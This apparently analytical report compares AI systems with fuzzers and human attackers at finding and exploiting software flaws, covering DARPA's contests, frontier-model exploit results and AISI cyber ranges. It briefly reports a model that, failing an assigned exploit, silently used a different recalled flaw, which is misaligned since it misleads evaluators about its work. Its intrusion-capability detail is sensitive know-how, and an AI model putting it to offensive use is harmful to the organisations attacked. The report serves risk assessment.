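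The scores are a poor guide to hacking skill. Mechanical Phish exploited the most targets but came third, and Xandra came second after exploiting only four. In *the only winning move*, fuzyll (2016) used DARPA's published data to calculate that a machine that did nothing would have scored about 258,500 points, enough for third place. Team Shellphish independently made the same calculation and got 255,678, which would also have placed third. Both figures may be slightly too high, because some exploits that failed against patched rivals might have worked against a machine that never patched.

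Doing nothing scored so well because the machines proved a flaw in only 20 of the 82 targets. Mechanical Phish patched nearly everything because its makers, Team Shellphish, had expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the targets. Entrants had crashed roughly that share in the 2015 qualifying round, where a crash counted as a success. Of the 78 patches Mechanical Phish generated, 10 broke the program and 7 slowed it too much. Team Shellphish estimated that their machine lost about 17,000 points to patching downtime, more than the gap between it and Mayhem.

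Mayhem won the nine-hour contest even though it stopped working partway through. Its operators noticed that it was no longer sending anything, but they were not allowed to touch it. It captured almost nothing after round 49, and from round 71 to round 94 it scored exactly as much as fuzyll's idle machine would have. The same round-by-round figures show that it earned nearly all of its advantage over the idle machine between rounds 7 and 26, a period of about two hours.

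The number of targets exploited is a better measure of what the machines could do, and the best machine exploited 15 of 82, or 18%. Writing exploits was harder than finding flaws. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but exploited only 15, partly because a stray line of code had disabled part of the system. The machines could clearly hack small programs, though not reliably.

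### Mayhem against human teams

The day after the final, Mayhem entered the DEF CON capture-the-flag contest, where fourteen of the world's best human teams were competing. Walker told reporters, in the announcement by DARPA (2016), that any finish except last would be shocking. Mayhem finished last. The final standings from the contest's organisers, LegitBS (2016), include these scores:

| Place | Team | Score |
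|---|---|---|
| 1 | PPP | 113,555 |
| 2 | b1o0p | 98,891 |
| 3 | DEFKOR | 97,468 |
| 10 | Shellphish | 78,044 |
| 14 | 侍 | 73,368 |
| 15 | Mayhem | 72,047 |

Mayhem was only 1,321 points behind the team above it, and it overtook human teams several times during the contest. The small gap may overstate how well it performed. The organisers had modelled their game on DARPA's, and if their scoring, like DARPA's, gave many points for leaving services alone, a low-scoring team and an idle one would have similar scores.

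Players interviewed for Vamosi's *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?* described handicaps on both sides. The DEF CON contest had about a dozen programs, all very hard, whereas DARPA had mixed easy and difficult ones. The DEF CON organisers had built their own version of the contest system and had little chance to test it with Mayhem. The network traffic records that teams received had the sender and receiver swapped. Human players noticed the mistake and allowed for it, but Mayhem couldn't use the records until Rebert spent much of a night on a fix, after which it found a few more crashes.

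The human teams had to learn an operating system that DARPA had invented for its own contest, although the qualifying round had given them some practice with it. They also had to keep track of fifteen teams' patches. The rules allowed Mayhem's makers to help it, as Rebert's repair shows. The winning team, PPP, included people who had worked on Mayhem for two years and knew the platform well.

Mayhem did beat the best humans at exploiting one bug. PPP's players had found that it let them write a single zero byte in the wrong place, but they judged it too awkward to exploit. Mayhem built an exploit from it in several stages, each of which corrupted the program's data in a way that made the next one possible. Several teams also copied Mayhem's patches instead of writing their own. Brumley credits the machine with precision and brute force, and humans with intuition about where to look. He ran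 the company that sold Mayhem, but PPP's players gave much the same account of the zero-byte bug.

### What made the contest easier than real hacking

The programs ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the contest. It had no files and only seven system calls, while Linux has more than 300. A symbolic execution engine needs a model of what every call does, so having so few calls saved the teams a lot of work. Team Shellphish thought that DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible.

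Price and colleagues describe the target programs as much smaller than most real network services, so small that the organisers padded them with a dummy document to keep the speed and memory measurements sensible. Every program was also certain to contain a flaw, whereas a real attacker may spend weeks on a program without knowing whether it has one.

The protections were weaker too. Mayhem's general patches added memory defences that modern operating systems already have.

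Finally, an automatic referee reported to each machine whether its exploit had worked. The machines did not have to choose a victim, get past a login page, move from one computer to another or avoid a security team. Of the five stages of an attack, they covered only finding a flaw and writing an exploit. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Phish*, compare their system to the first self-driving cars, which DARPA tested in the desert. They write that it would struggle with real software as much as those cars would have struggled in a city.

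### Is generality what changed?

Autonomy alone cannot separate a dangerous AI model from older machines. A rule that treats a model as dangerous once it can "autonomously find and exploit vulnerabilities" would set a condition that Mechanical Phish literally met in 2016. Its makers then published the code.

Autonomy is also probably not what an attacker needs most. The contest rules required it, but a criminal whose program stalls can restart it, as Mayhem's operators would have done if DARPA had let them. Autonomy makes attacks cheaper and allows more of them at once, which matters a lot to someone who wants to attack thousands of companies, but it doesn't make any single attack more likely to succeed.

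Arguably, the real change since 2016 is generality. The 2016 machines worked on one artificial system and a few kinds of flaw, while a language model can take on almost any software. On the day of the final, the digital-rights group EFF argued that the contest's tools posed little danger because anyone who wanted to use them on ordinary computers would have to modify them heavily. It advised researchers to ask what types of system a tool could target. The reversed traffic records are a smaller example of this narrowness, since one swapped field was enough to defeat Mayhem until a person stepped in. Brumley accepts that such a machine looks only for the kinds of flaw its makers programmed it to find.

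However, the older tools were less narrow than the contest makes them look. In an earlier study, Brumley's group ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a widely used version of Linux, without simplifying them for the test. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that opened a command shell, at about $21 per exploit. But fewer than 1% of the programs yielded an exploit, and many programs of this kind run only for a user who is already on the machine, so an exploit for one often gives an outsider no way in.

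Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and like autonomy it is not enough on its own. An early chatbot would attempt any hacking task and fail at nearly all of them. To compare a new model with the 2016 machines, a tester would need to know how many kinds of real target it can exploit, how often it succeeds, and how many hours of human work it takes to prepare it for each new kind. The 2016 machines took a great deal of preparation. Mechanical Phish took about three person-years to build, and ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* reports thousands of hours of work on Mayhem over two years, all for an operating system with seven system calls. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge of 2023–2025, entrants that combined the same methods with language models worked on real software such as the Linux kernel.

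## Do AI models find and exploit flaws that the older tools miss?

Since late 2024, language models have found vulnerabilities that fuzzers had missed in years of searching the same programs. In 2026 they began writing exploits for browsers and operating systems, which the automatic exploit generators of the 2010s could not do. How much attackers gain from this is less clear. Sometimes a fuzzer missed a flaw only because nobody had written a harness for that code. A competent programmer could have written one, so the model mostly saves that programmer's time. The model adds more when a fuzzer ran the faulty code millions of times and still missed the flaw, because more fuzzing would not easily have found it.

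### Flaws in heavily fuzzed software

In October 2024 an AI agent called Big Sleep found a memory flaw in the database engine SQLite that OSS-Fuzz and the SQLite developers' own extensive tests had missed (Google Project Zero, 2024). Google's security researchers built the agent with Google DeepMind and ran it on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro. They showed it recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the changes had left unfixed. Human attackers search the same way, because fixing one flaw often leaves similar ones in place. The agent found a function that treated a special marker, −1, as an ordinary column number and so wrote outside its block of memory. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day it was reported, before it reached an official release.

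OSS-Fuzz could not have found this flaw because its harness left out the extension that contained the faulty function. Another SQLite harness included an older version of the function, without the flaw. The Big Sleep team therefore ran the fuzzer AFL on the same program they had given the agent, with sample inputs that contained the necessary keywords. AFL had not found the flaw after 150 processor-hours. Code coverage apparently gave AFL no useful guidance, and AFL could find the flaw quickly only if it started from an input very close to the one that caused the crash.

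That was a modest test, about six days on one processor, and AFL is poorly suited to database queries because the database program rejects most altered queries as invalid. The team thought in 2024 that a fuzzer built for that particular target would probably be at least as effective as their agent.

Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw in 2025, which The Hacker News (2025) described as affecting every version before 3.50.2. Google credited the agent with stopping attackers who were preparing to exploit the flaw. But Google refused to explain how, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, so outsiders cannot compare the agent's work with what a fuzzer would have done.

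The model's contribution is easier to isolate when it only writes the harness and an ordinary fuzzer does the searching. Google's OSS-Fuzz team started using language models this way in August 2023, and Google (2024) reported that the work had uncovered a vulnerability in OpenSSL. The model had found a way to test the code that the people who wrote OpenSSL's 139 harnesses had not. Even so, the gain is more in the labour of writing harnesses than in searching power. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, finds the same pattern across the field. Agents take over the parts of fuzzing that need reasoning, such as writing harnesses and sample inputs, and the rest of the process stays the same.

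*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a 16-year-old vulnerability that the model found and fuzzers had missed. It is in FFmpeg, a video library fuzzed so heavily that researchers have written whole papers about fuzzing it. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and records which slice owns each part of the picture. In that record, the number 65,535 also means "no slice". Ordinary videos use a handful of slices per frame, but a frame with 65,536 of them includes a real slice numbered 65,535. FFmpeg confuses that slice with the "no slice" marker and writes outside its memory.

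Automated tools had run the faulty FFmpeg code five million times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic's statement in Tom's Hardware. Increasing the number of slices from a thousand to ten thousand doesn't run any new code, so a coverage-guided fuzzer probably got no feedback that it was getting closer to the flaw. A model that reads the code can notice that two numbers have different sizes. However, Carlini and colleagues thought this flaw would be hard to exploit, so an attacker would have gained little from it. The search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000, and also found several other flaws.

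Their best-known find, a 27-year-old flaw that lets an outsider crash machines running the operating system OpenBSD, is weaker evidence that AI models find flaws fuzzers miss. Triggering it requires a number that meets two seemingly contradictory conditions, which is possible only when a subtraction overflows. Carlini and colleagues don't report how much anyone had fuzzed this code, so the flaw's age mainly shows that human reviewers overlooked it. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

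In a broader test, Anthropic ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand OSS-Fuzz projects and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each produced around 250 crashes on the two lowest steps and one on the third. Mythos Preview produced 595 on the two lowest steps and a handful on the next two, and it reached the top step, hijacking the program's control flow, on ten fully patched targets.

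OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed all these projects, so the 595 crashes come close to measuring what the model adds to years of ordinary fuzzing. They overstate it somewhat, because OSS-Fuzz still finds bugs in these projects and would have caught some of the 595 too. Anthropic also did not report spending the same money on a fresh round of fuzzing for comparison.

Models have their clearest advantage with logic bugs, like the one in the online shop. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes these bugs as a continuing weakness of fuzzers. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found ways around login checks, as well as a flaw in a widely used cryptography library that let an attacker bypass certificate checks.

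The drawback is that a person has to confirm each logic bug. The model checks memory errors with the same sanitizers as fuzzers, and Anthropic's team had not yet seen a false alarm from them. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities of all kinds in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726 (91%), and developers had fixed 97. Anthropic sends the most severe reports for review first, so the confirmed share of the remaining 21,000 or so may differ.

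### The AI Cyber Challenge

The best measurement of what language models add to fuzzing comes from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which held its final in August 2025. Cyber reasoning systems from seven teams ran without human help for about 143 hours on real open-source C and Java programs. The programs had between 16,000 and 4.9 million lines of code, far more than the small services used in the 2016 contest. The organisers planted 63 flaws and wrote most of them themselves, so that those flaws could not have been in any language model's training data.

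Proving a flaw was easier than in 2016, however, because a system only had to submit an input that triggered it. The challenge therefore tested finding and patching flaws, but not exploiting them.

According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), taking an average of 45 minutes per patch. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems found 37% and patched 25%. DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the contest's records, counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

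Zhang and colleagues also measured what ordinary fuzzing would have found. They ran fuzzers in parallel, without language models, on each harness that could reach a planted flaw. Each run used 16 processor cores for up to six hours, and they combined the results of three runs.

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by plain fuzzing | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Found by at least one team's system but not by plain fuzzing | 8 | 14 | 22 |
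| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

By this count, the AI systems raised the share of planted flaws found from 54% to 89%. The gain was small in C, where fuzzing had already found three quarters, and large in Java, where fuzzing had found about a sixth. Java programs often require input in complicated formats, and many of the Java flaws make the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly.

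The test favoured fuzzing because Zhang and colleagues ran it on harnesses they knew to be vulnerable, while the teams had to search all of them. The organisers had also chosen many of the C flaws to be easy to find, because they wanted to test patching. But the fuzzing lasted only six hours, and a longer run or better sample inputs would have caught more flaws.

Of the 22 flaws that plain fuzzing could not find, 15 were in tasks where the system could see a recent code change and knew that any planted flaw was in it. Language models are good at reading such a change and working backwards to an input that triggers the flaw. An attacker who watches an open-source project's public code changes has a similar hint, but no assurance that a flaw is there. In other cases, the input had to pass through compression, text encoding or a pattern check before it reached the faulty code. The seven flaws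 that everyone missed included two in C that required several cryptographic steps in a row, and the models' reasoning errors accumulated over those steps.

Zhang and colleagues credit the language models with most of the gain, because nearly every team had added them to its fuzzers and few had improved the fuzzers in other ways. Three teams used little more than basic fuzzing plus language models, and each found several flaws that plain fuzzing missed. But nobody tested the models' contribution by rerunning each system with its language models switched off.

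The scores point to a larger role for fuzzing than this suggests. The team 42-b3yond-6ug built its system around traditional fuzzing and limited language models to supporting jobs such as writing sample inputs. It earned 70.1 points for proving flaws, second only to the winner, Team Atlanta, with 79.6. Its ranking flatters it, since two rivals' systems stopped scoring partway through, probably because they ran out of disk space. Reliability mattered so much that a system using only standard techniques, if it had kept running, could have finished in the top three. (Several of the researchers behind this analysis belonged to Team Atlanta.)

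DARPA also publicised an average cost of $152 per task. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any successful proof, patch, assessment of a bug report or bundle of these, and puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. These figures imply about 2,400 successful tasks, far more than the number of distinct flaws and patches, so the average seems to include many duplicates. One team's system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing total spending by the 72 different flaws in DARPA's count gives about $5,000 per flaw. That figure also covers patching and seven teams searching for the same flaws separately, so one team working alone could spend less per flaw.

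After the contest, the finalists found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects in a follow-up programme that ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), which describes a later version of one finalist's system, reports 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities, 26 of them confirmed by developers, in 19 projects that OSS-Fuzz covers.

### From flaw to exploit

The older tools are much weaker at writing exploits than at finding flaws. For a new flaw in a hardened target, the realistic alternative to having a model write the exploit is having a human specialist write it.

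In January 2026, Sean Heelan gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a zero-day in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, and asked them to write exploits under several modern protections. They wrote more than 40, and GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios. The hardest took it a little over three hours and cost about $50, or about $150 including parallel attempts. But Heelan cautions that the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox have at least ten times as much code as QuickJS and are far more complex. The agents also got past the protections through known gaps, as human exploit writers usually do.

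Within three months, Mythos Preview was writing exploits for Firefox's engine. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 on a set of known flaws in the engine, and it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. Carlini and colleagues also gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It picked 40 as promising and wrote working exploits for more than half of them, each giving an ordinary user full control.

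One of these kernel flaws shows how a fuzzer and a model can complement each other. Syzkaller found it in 2024, but the crash report misleadingly labelled it an out-of-bounds read, because the sanitizer reports only the first error. The faulty code then wrote to the same place, and Mythos Preview built its exploit on that write.

In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine, but it could not exploit any of them because of the kernel's layered defences. Carlini and colleagues write that expert testers thought some of the exploits it did produce would have taken them weeks to develop. The testers were estimating from finished exploits, and nobody timed an expert on the same flaws.

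OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 after classifying it at the company's highest level of cyber risk. ExploitBench tests a model's ability to write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The model receives the vulnerable code, the patch and a short description, and earns points for each of 16 steps toward running its own code. A flaw counts as fully solved if the model runs its own code in any of five attempts. Astra scored 100%, against 78.5% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which collects the published scores.

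OpenAI questioned the result. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra received the details of one flaw, failed to exploit it, and instead used a different V8 flaw from 2024 that it recalled. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a retest on 20 high-severity V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, according to noze's figures.

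The fall from 100% to 39% does not measure memorisation alone. The newer flaws may be harder, and OpenAI describes the retest by how often the model ran its own code, a stricter standard than giving credit for partial steps. Still, the retest is the better guide to how Astra handles an unfamiliar flaw. Along the way, Astra also found two zero-days in V8 and used them in its exploits.

OpenAI then tried Astra on real, hardened software without giving it a known flaw to start from. Its experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. In a browser, Astra found several zero-days and combined them into an attack that ran code outside the sandbox, the barrier that separates web pages from the rest of the computer. This took 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the browser they had supplied lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra needed another 12 hours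 to adapt the attack to it. On an operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control in 12 hours.

Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, reached a more cautious conclusion. Its FrontierCyber test uses current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest group, and Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In one of Irregular's tests, Astra broke into the JavaScript engine of a common browser with the sandbox switched off. OpenAI claims a stronger browser result than anything Irregular observed. The difference may come from the choice of targets or the effort allowed, since OpenAI let Astra run up to 64 copies of itself as helpers for more than a day.

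The cyber section of the system card compares Astra only with GPT-5.6 Sol and gives no score for a fuzzer, an exploitation framework or a human expert. OpenAI does make such comparisons in the card's biology section, which sets several of Astra's scores against those of PhD-level scientists and one against a free program for designing DNA sequences. The cyber results show that Astra is much better than its predecessor, but not how much it adds for an attacker who already has a skilled exploit writer.

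### Why clean comparisons are rare

Models are hard to compare with fuzzers, partly because AI agents use fuzzers themselves. In the AI Cyber Challenge, five of the seven systems passed the language models' failed attempts to fuzzers, which altered them until some worked, and three passed information from the fuzzers back to the models. A flaw found this way can't be credited to either one alone. This matters less for judging marginal risk, since a real attacker would also use both. Zhang and colleagues published one of the few comparisons of the older tools alone, which found 34 flaws, with the older tools plus models, which found 56.

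Budgets are also hard to compare, because a fuzzer uses processor time while a model uses tokens, the fragments of text that developers charge for. The exchange rate between them can decide the result. If a processor-hour costs 4 cents, the Big Sleep team's 150 hours of AFL cost $6, while the $10,000 that Anthropic spent on FFmpeg would buy 250,000 hours, or about 28 years on a single processor. Each doubling of a fuzzer's budget adds only about as many new bugs as the one before, so those 28 years might still have missed the flaw with 65,536 slices, but nobody has tried it.

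In studies that give AI-based tools and ordinary fuzzers equal time, the results depend on the length of the run. *Semantic-Aware Fuzzing* (2025) tested fuzzers that let a language model choose how to alter the inputs. In one-hour runs they beat the ordinary fuzzer AFL++ on four of six programs, but the advantage did not always last in longer runs. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) compared model-written tests with OSS-Fuzz over three hours. The model's tests reached more code in most of the libraries, but OSS-Fuzz reached more in SQLite and the image library libpng, which contain a lot of code for handling malformed input. Short runs favour a model because it already knows file formats that a fuzzer has to discover by trial. Even with equal time, using a model costs more because of its tokens.

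A model's training data may include known flaws and their published exploits. This contamination affects public tests most. Scores on Cybench, a common set of hacking puzzles, rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, and its maintainers lowered some older scores because of contamination. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* compares these scores with results on the company's own private puzzles. Success on the hard private puzzles stayed near zero until mid-2025 and reached about 60% by late that year, so contamination inflates some scores but does not explain the progress.

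Testing models on zero-days removes the contamination but favours the model. Once OSS-Fuzz has searched a program for years and its developers have fixed the reported flaws, those that remain are by definition the ones this fuzzing missed. Any new method that finds a flaw there will seem able to find what fuzzers cannot, because the comparison leaves out the thousands of flaws that fuzzers found first. A fair test would also have a fuzzer search code that only a model had cleaned. Planted flaws come closer to a fair test because both methods are judged against the same list, and there the results were less one-sided. Plain fuzzing found two of the planted flaws that all seven AI systems missed, a figure obtained by subtraction from DARPA's total.

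## How do AI agents compare with human attackers across a whole intrusion?

Finding a flaw and writing an exploit are only the start of an intrusion. In the later stages, the older tools still leave the decisions to a person, so the baseline for AI agents is mostly skilled human attackers, who are very capable but scarce and expensive.

### What human attackers cost

A red team is usually a handful of specialists. The client gives them a goal, such as reaching the payment system, and sets limits on what they may damage. Few of the client's staff know about the exercise. The team studies the organisation from outside, gets in (often with a deceptive email), plants a tool such as Cobalt Strike, and moves towards the goal slowly enough to avoid alarms. Afterwards it tells the client which warnings the defenders missed.

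Penetration tests are more common and cheaper. The testers look for as many vulnerabilities as they can in an agreed set of systems, and the client's IT staff normally know about the test. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that most tests take one to two weeks and gives the average pay of a US penetration tester as $125,034 a year, or about $60 an hour. Two weeks of one tester's time therefore costs about $4,800 in wages.

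A red-team exercise lasts longer. EU rules for testing major financial firms require at least twelve weeks of active attack. Four specialists working full time for twelve weeks would cost about $115,000 in wages, and the client also pays for planning, overheads and the security firm's profit.

Criminals can buy parts of an attack ready-made. Access brokers break into organisations and sell the way in, such as a working password for remote login. The security company KELA examined more than 1,000 such offers from July 2020 to June 2021. The median price was $1,000, but a few much more valuable victims raised the average to $5,400. Ransomware developers lease out their encrypting software in return for a share of the ransom. When the US Justice Department charged the alleged head of the LockBit ransomware group in May 2024, it said he usually took 20% and the "affiliate" who carried out the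 attack kept 80%.

The affiliate's share is partly payment for risk, but it also suggests that the work of getting from a purchased password to the systems worth encrypting is hard to buy. An AI agent that only finds a way in would save a criminal about $1,000 on a typical victim, while one that also did the affiliate's work would replace the expensive part of the attack, and a criminal could run many copies of it at once.

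### Testers and agents on a live university network

Lin and colleagues, a Stanford-led group, had ten security professionals and several AI agents attack the same real network at a large university's computer science department. The network included about 8,000 machines, and the university scanned it every month for vulnerabilities and enforced strict patching. Each participant, human or AI, got a student-level account and a virtual machine loaded with standard hacking tools. The professionals received $2,000 each and worked for up to ten hours over four days.

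Lin and colleagues tested six existing agents and ARTEMIS, which they built themselves. ARTEMIS is a scaffold, meaning software that gives a model tools, instructions and a memory. A supervising model assigns jobs to helper agents, up to eight at a time in this test, and another component checks reports before submitting them. One version ran entirely on GPT-5, and the other mixed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

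Each valid vulnerability earned points for how hard it was to find and exploit, plus a severity bonus of 1 to 8 points. Participants who confirmed a flaw without exploiting it lost points. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first 10 counted.

| Place | Participant | Reports submitted | Valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
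| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| 8 | Sixth-best professional | 4 | 100% | 53.0 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| 13 | Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The mixed version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Lin and colleagues designed both the agent and the scoring rule, but the result does not depend much on the rule. The mixed version would still have come second on severity points alone, and third on difficulty points alone. Chance is a bigger concern, because the group considered its sample too small for statistical tests. The winning professional had studied the university's public systems before receiving the virtual machine.

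Three of the existing agents found nothing, because two refused the task and one stalled while mapping the network. GPT-5 scored 53.2 in ARTEMIS, 38.6 in OpenAI's Codex and 19.4 in CyAgent, a research scaffold. On Cybench's hacking puzzles, however, it solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. The choice of scaffold hardly matters for short puzzles but matters a great deal on a large network, where the agent has to keep track of many leads for hours. Testing a strong model in a weak scaffold will therefore underestimate the model's ability.

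A much larger share of the agents' reports were false alarms. Going by the percentages in the ranking, the ten professionals submitted 71 reports, of which 2 were wrong, while the two versions of ARTEMIS submitted 22, of which 7 were wrong. In one case ARTEMIS reported that a default password had worked because the server returned a success code, but the server had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed immediately.

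False alarms change the cost comparison. Lin and colleagues write in their abstract that some versions of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. But the $18 version came seventh, and the version that came second cost $59 an hour. The next table applies these rates to the ten scored hours, then adds a hypothetical hour of a professional's time to check each report.

| | Cost of ten hours | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding | Cost per valid finding with checking |
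|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | $182 | 6 | $30 | $140 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | $590 | 9 | $66 | $139 |
| Average professional | $600 | 6.9 | $87 | $149 |

If each report takes an hour to check, the agents lose nearly all of their price advantage. Checking may take less time in practice, and models have become cheaper and more accurate since 2025. An attacker wouldn't have the same checking expense, but each false lead can cause a failed login or a crash that defenders notice.

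The professionals and ARTEMIS also missed different things. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a graphical remote-control page, which ARTEMIS could not operate properly. Both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server-management page that no professional got into. The professionals' browsers would not load the page because its encryption was outdated, but ARTEMIS was not using a browser. ARTEMIS could also follow many leads at once, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it.

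Lin and colleagues then gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, and it found each of them at least once. They conclude that it had more trouble recognising the signs of a flaw than exploiting one. An attacker who knows where to look could give the agent similar hints, so a person and an agent together might have done better than either alone, but the group did not test that combination.

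The study compared AI agents with penetration testers but did not test a full intrusion, since participants scored by reporting flaws and did not have to reach any particular system. The best professionals tended to use one break-in to get further into the network, while ARTEMIS usually submitted its finding and moved on. Participants also did not have to avoid detection, because the IT department knew about the test and approved actions that it would normally have blocked.

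### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

AISI's cyber ranges come closer to a whole intrusion because the model has to reach a set goal through a chain of machines. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its 32-step corporate range. At a penetration tester's average pay, that would cost about $1,200.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that it completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A later version of Mythos finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in 3 of 10. The earlier version had failed Cooling Tower, but it got stuck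 in the ordinary office part of the network before it reached the industrial equipment.

Small gains in reliability have a large effect on a long chain of steps. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need to succeed at 96.3% of steps to finish the chain 30% of the time, and at 98.4% to finish it 60% of the time. But each version had only ten attempts, so two equally good versions could easily finish 3 and 6 times by chance.

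The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems, and it then built harder ranges. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the US security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design.

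*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Windows network in three separate parts, for office work, administration and research. Its protections include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for the most powerful accounts, and malware detection on each machine. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has no deliberate route through it, unlike The Last Ones. The model started on an attacker's computer with a connection to the network but no password. Its goal was to take control of the research part by recovering a stored secret that represents the administrator's password.

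| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

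The median cost of $168 would pay for less than three hours of a professional tester's time, so the model is cheaper unless a specialist could solve Zero Energy in that time. The $168 does not include the work of setting up the agent.

Twelve successes in twelve runs do not prove that the model always succeeds. If its true success rate on this network were *p*, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be *p*¹². The lowest rate that would still produce such a streak at least 5% of the time satisfies

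*p*¹² = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

The result is therefore consistent with a true success rate as low as 78%, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes gives 76%. Either rate would be more than enough for an attacker who can try several times.

This bound applies only to further runs against Zero Energy. AISI has tested one hardened company network, and one success out of one gives a lower bound of only 5% on the share of such networks the model could break into. All twelve runs may have succeeded because of some feature that few other networks share.

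Testing on a single network can also make the gap between two models look larger than it is. On Zero Energy, GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra always did. On CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack scenarios from the testing company Irregular, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59% between the same two models. A moderate improvement across many targets can look like a jump from 0% to 100% on one target that is too hard for the weaker model but not for the stronger one.

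### How much easier Zero Energy was than a real company

The most important of the AISI caveats Zorz lists is that nobody was defending the network. Detection software ran automatically, but no security team read its alerts, cut off the intruder or reset passwords. AISI also reported that the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. This is impressive problem-solving, but some of it was presumably trial and error against running systems, which is what a security team is most likely to notice.

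A mistake in the range's setup also made it easier to get in. The router let the model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network, so the model could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. This matters less for marginal risk at the many companies where criminals can already buy access. It matters more for a company as careful as the fictional one, where access is presumably harder to buy.

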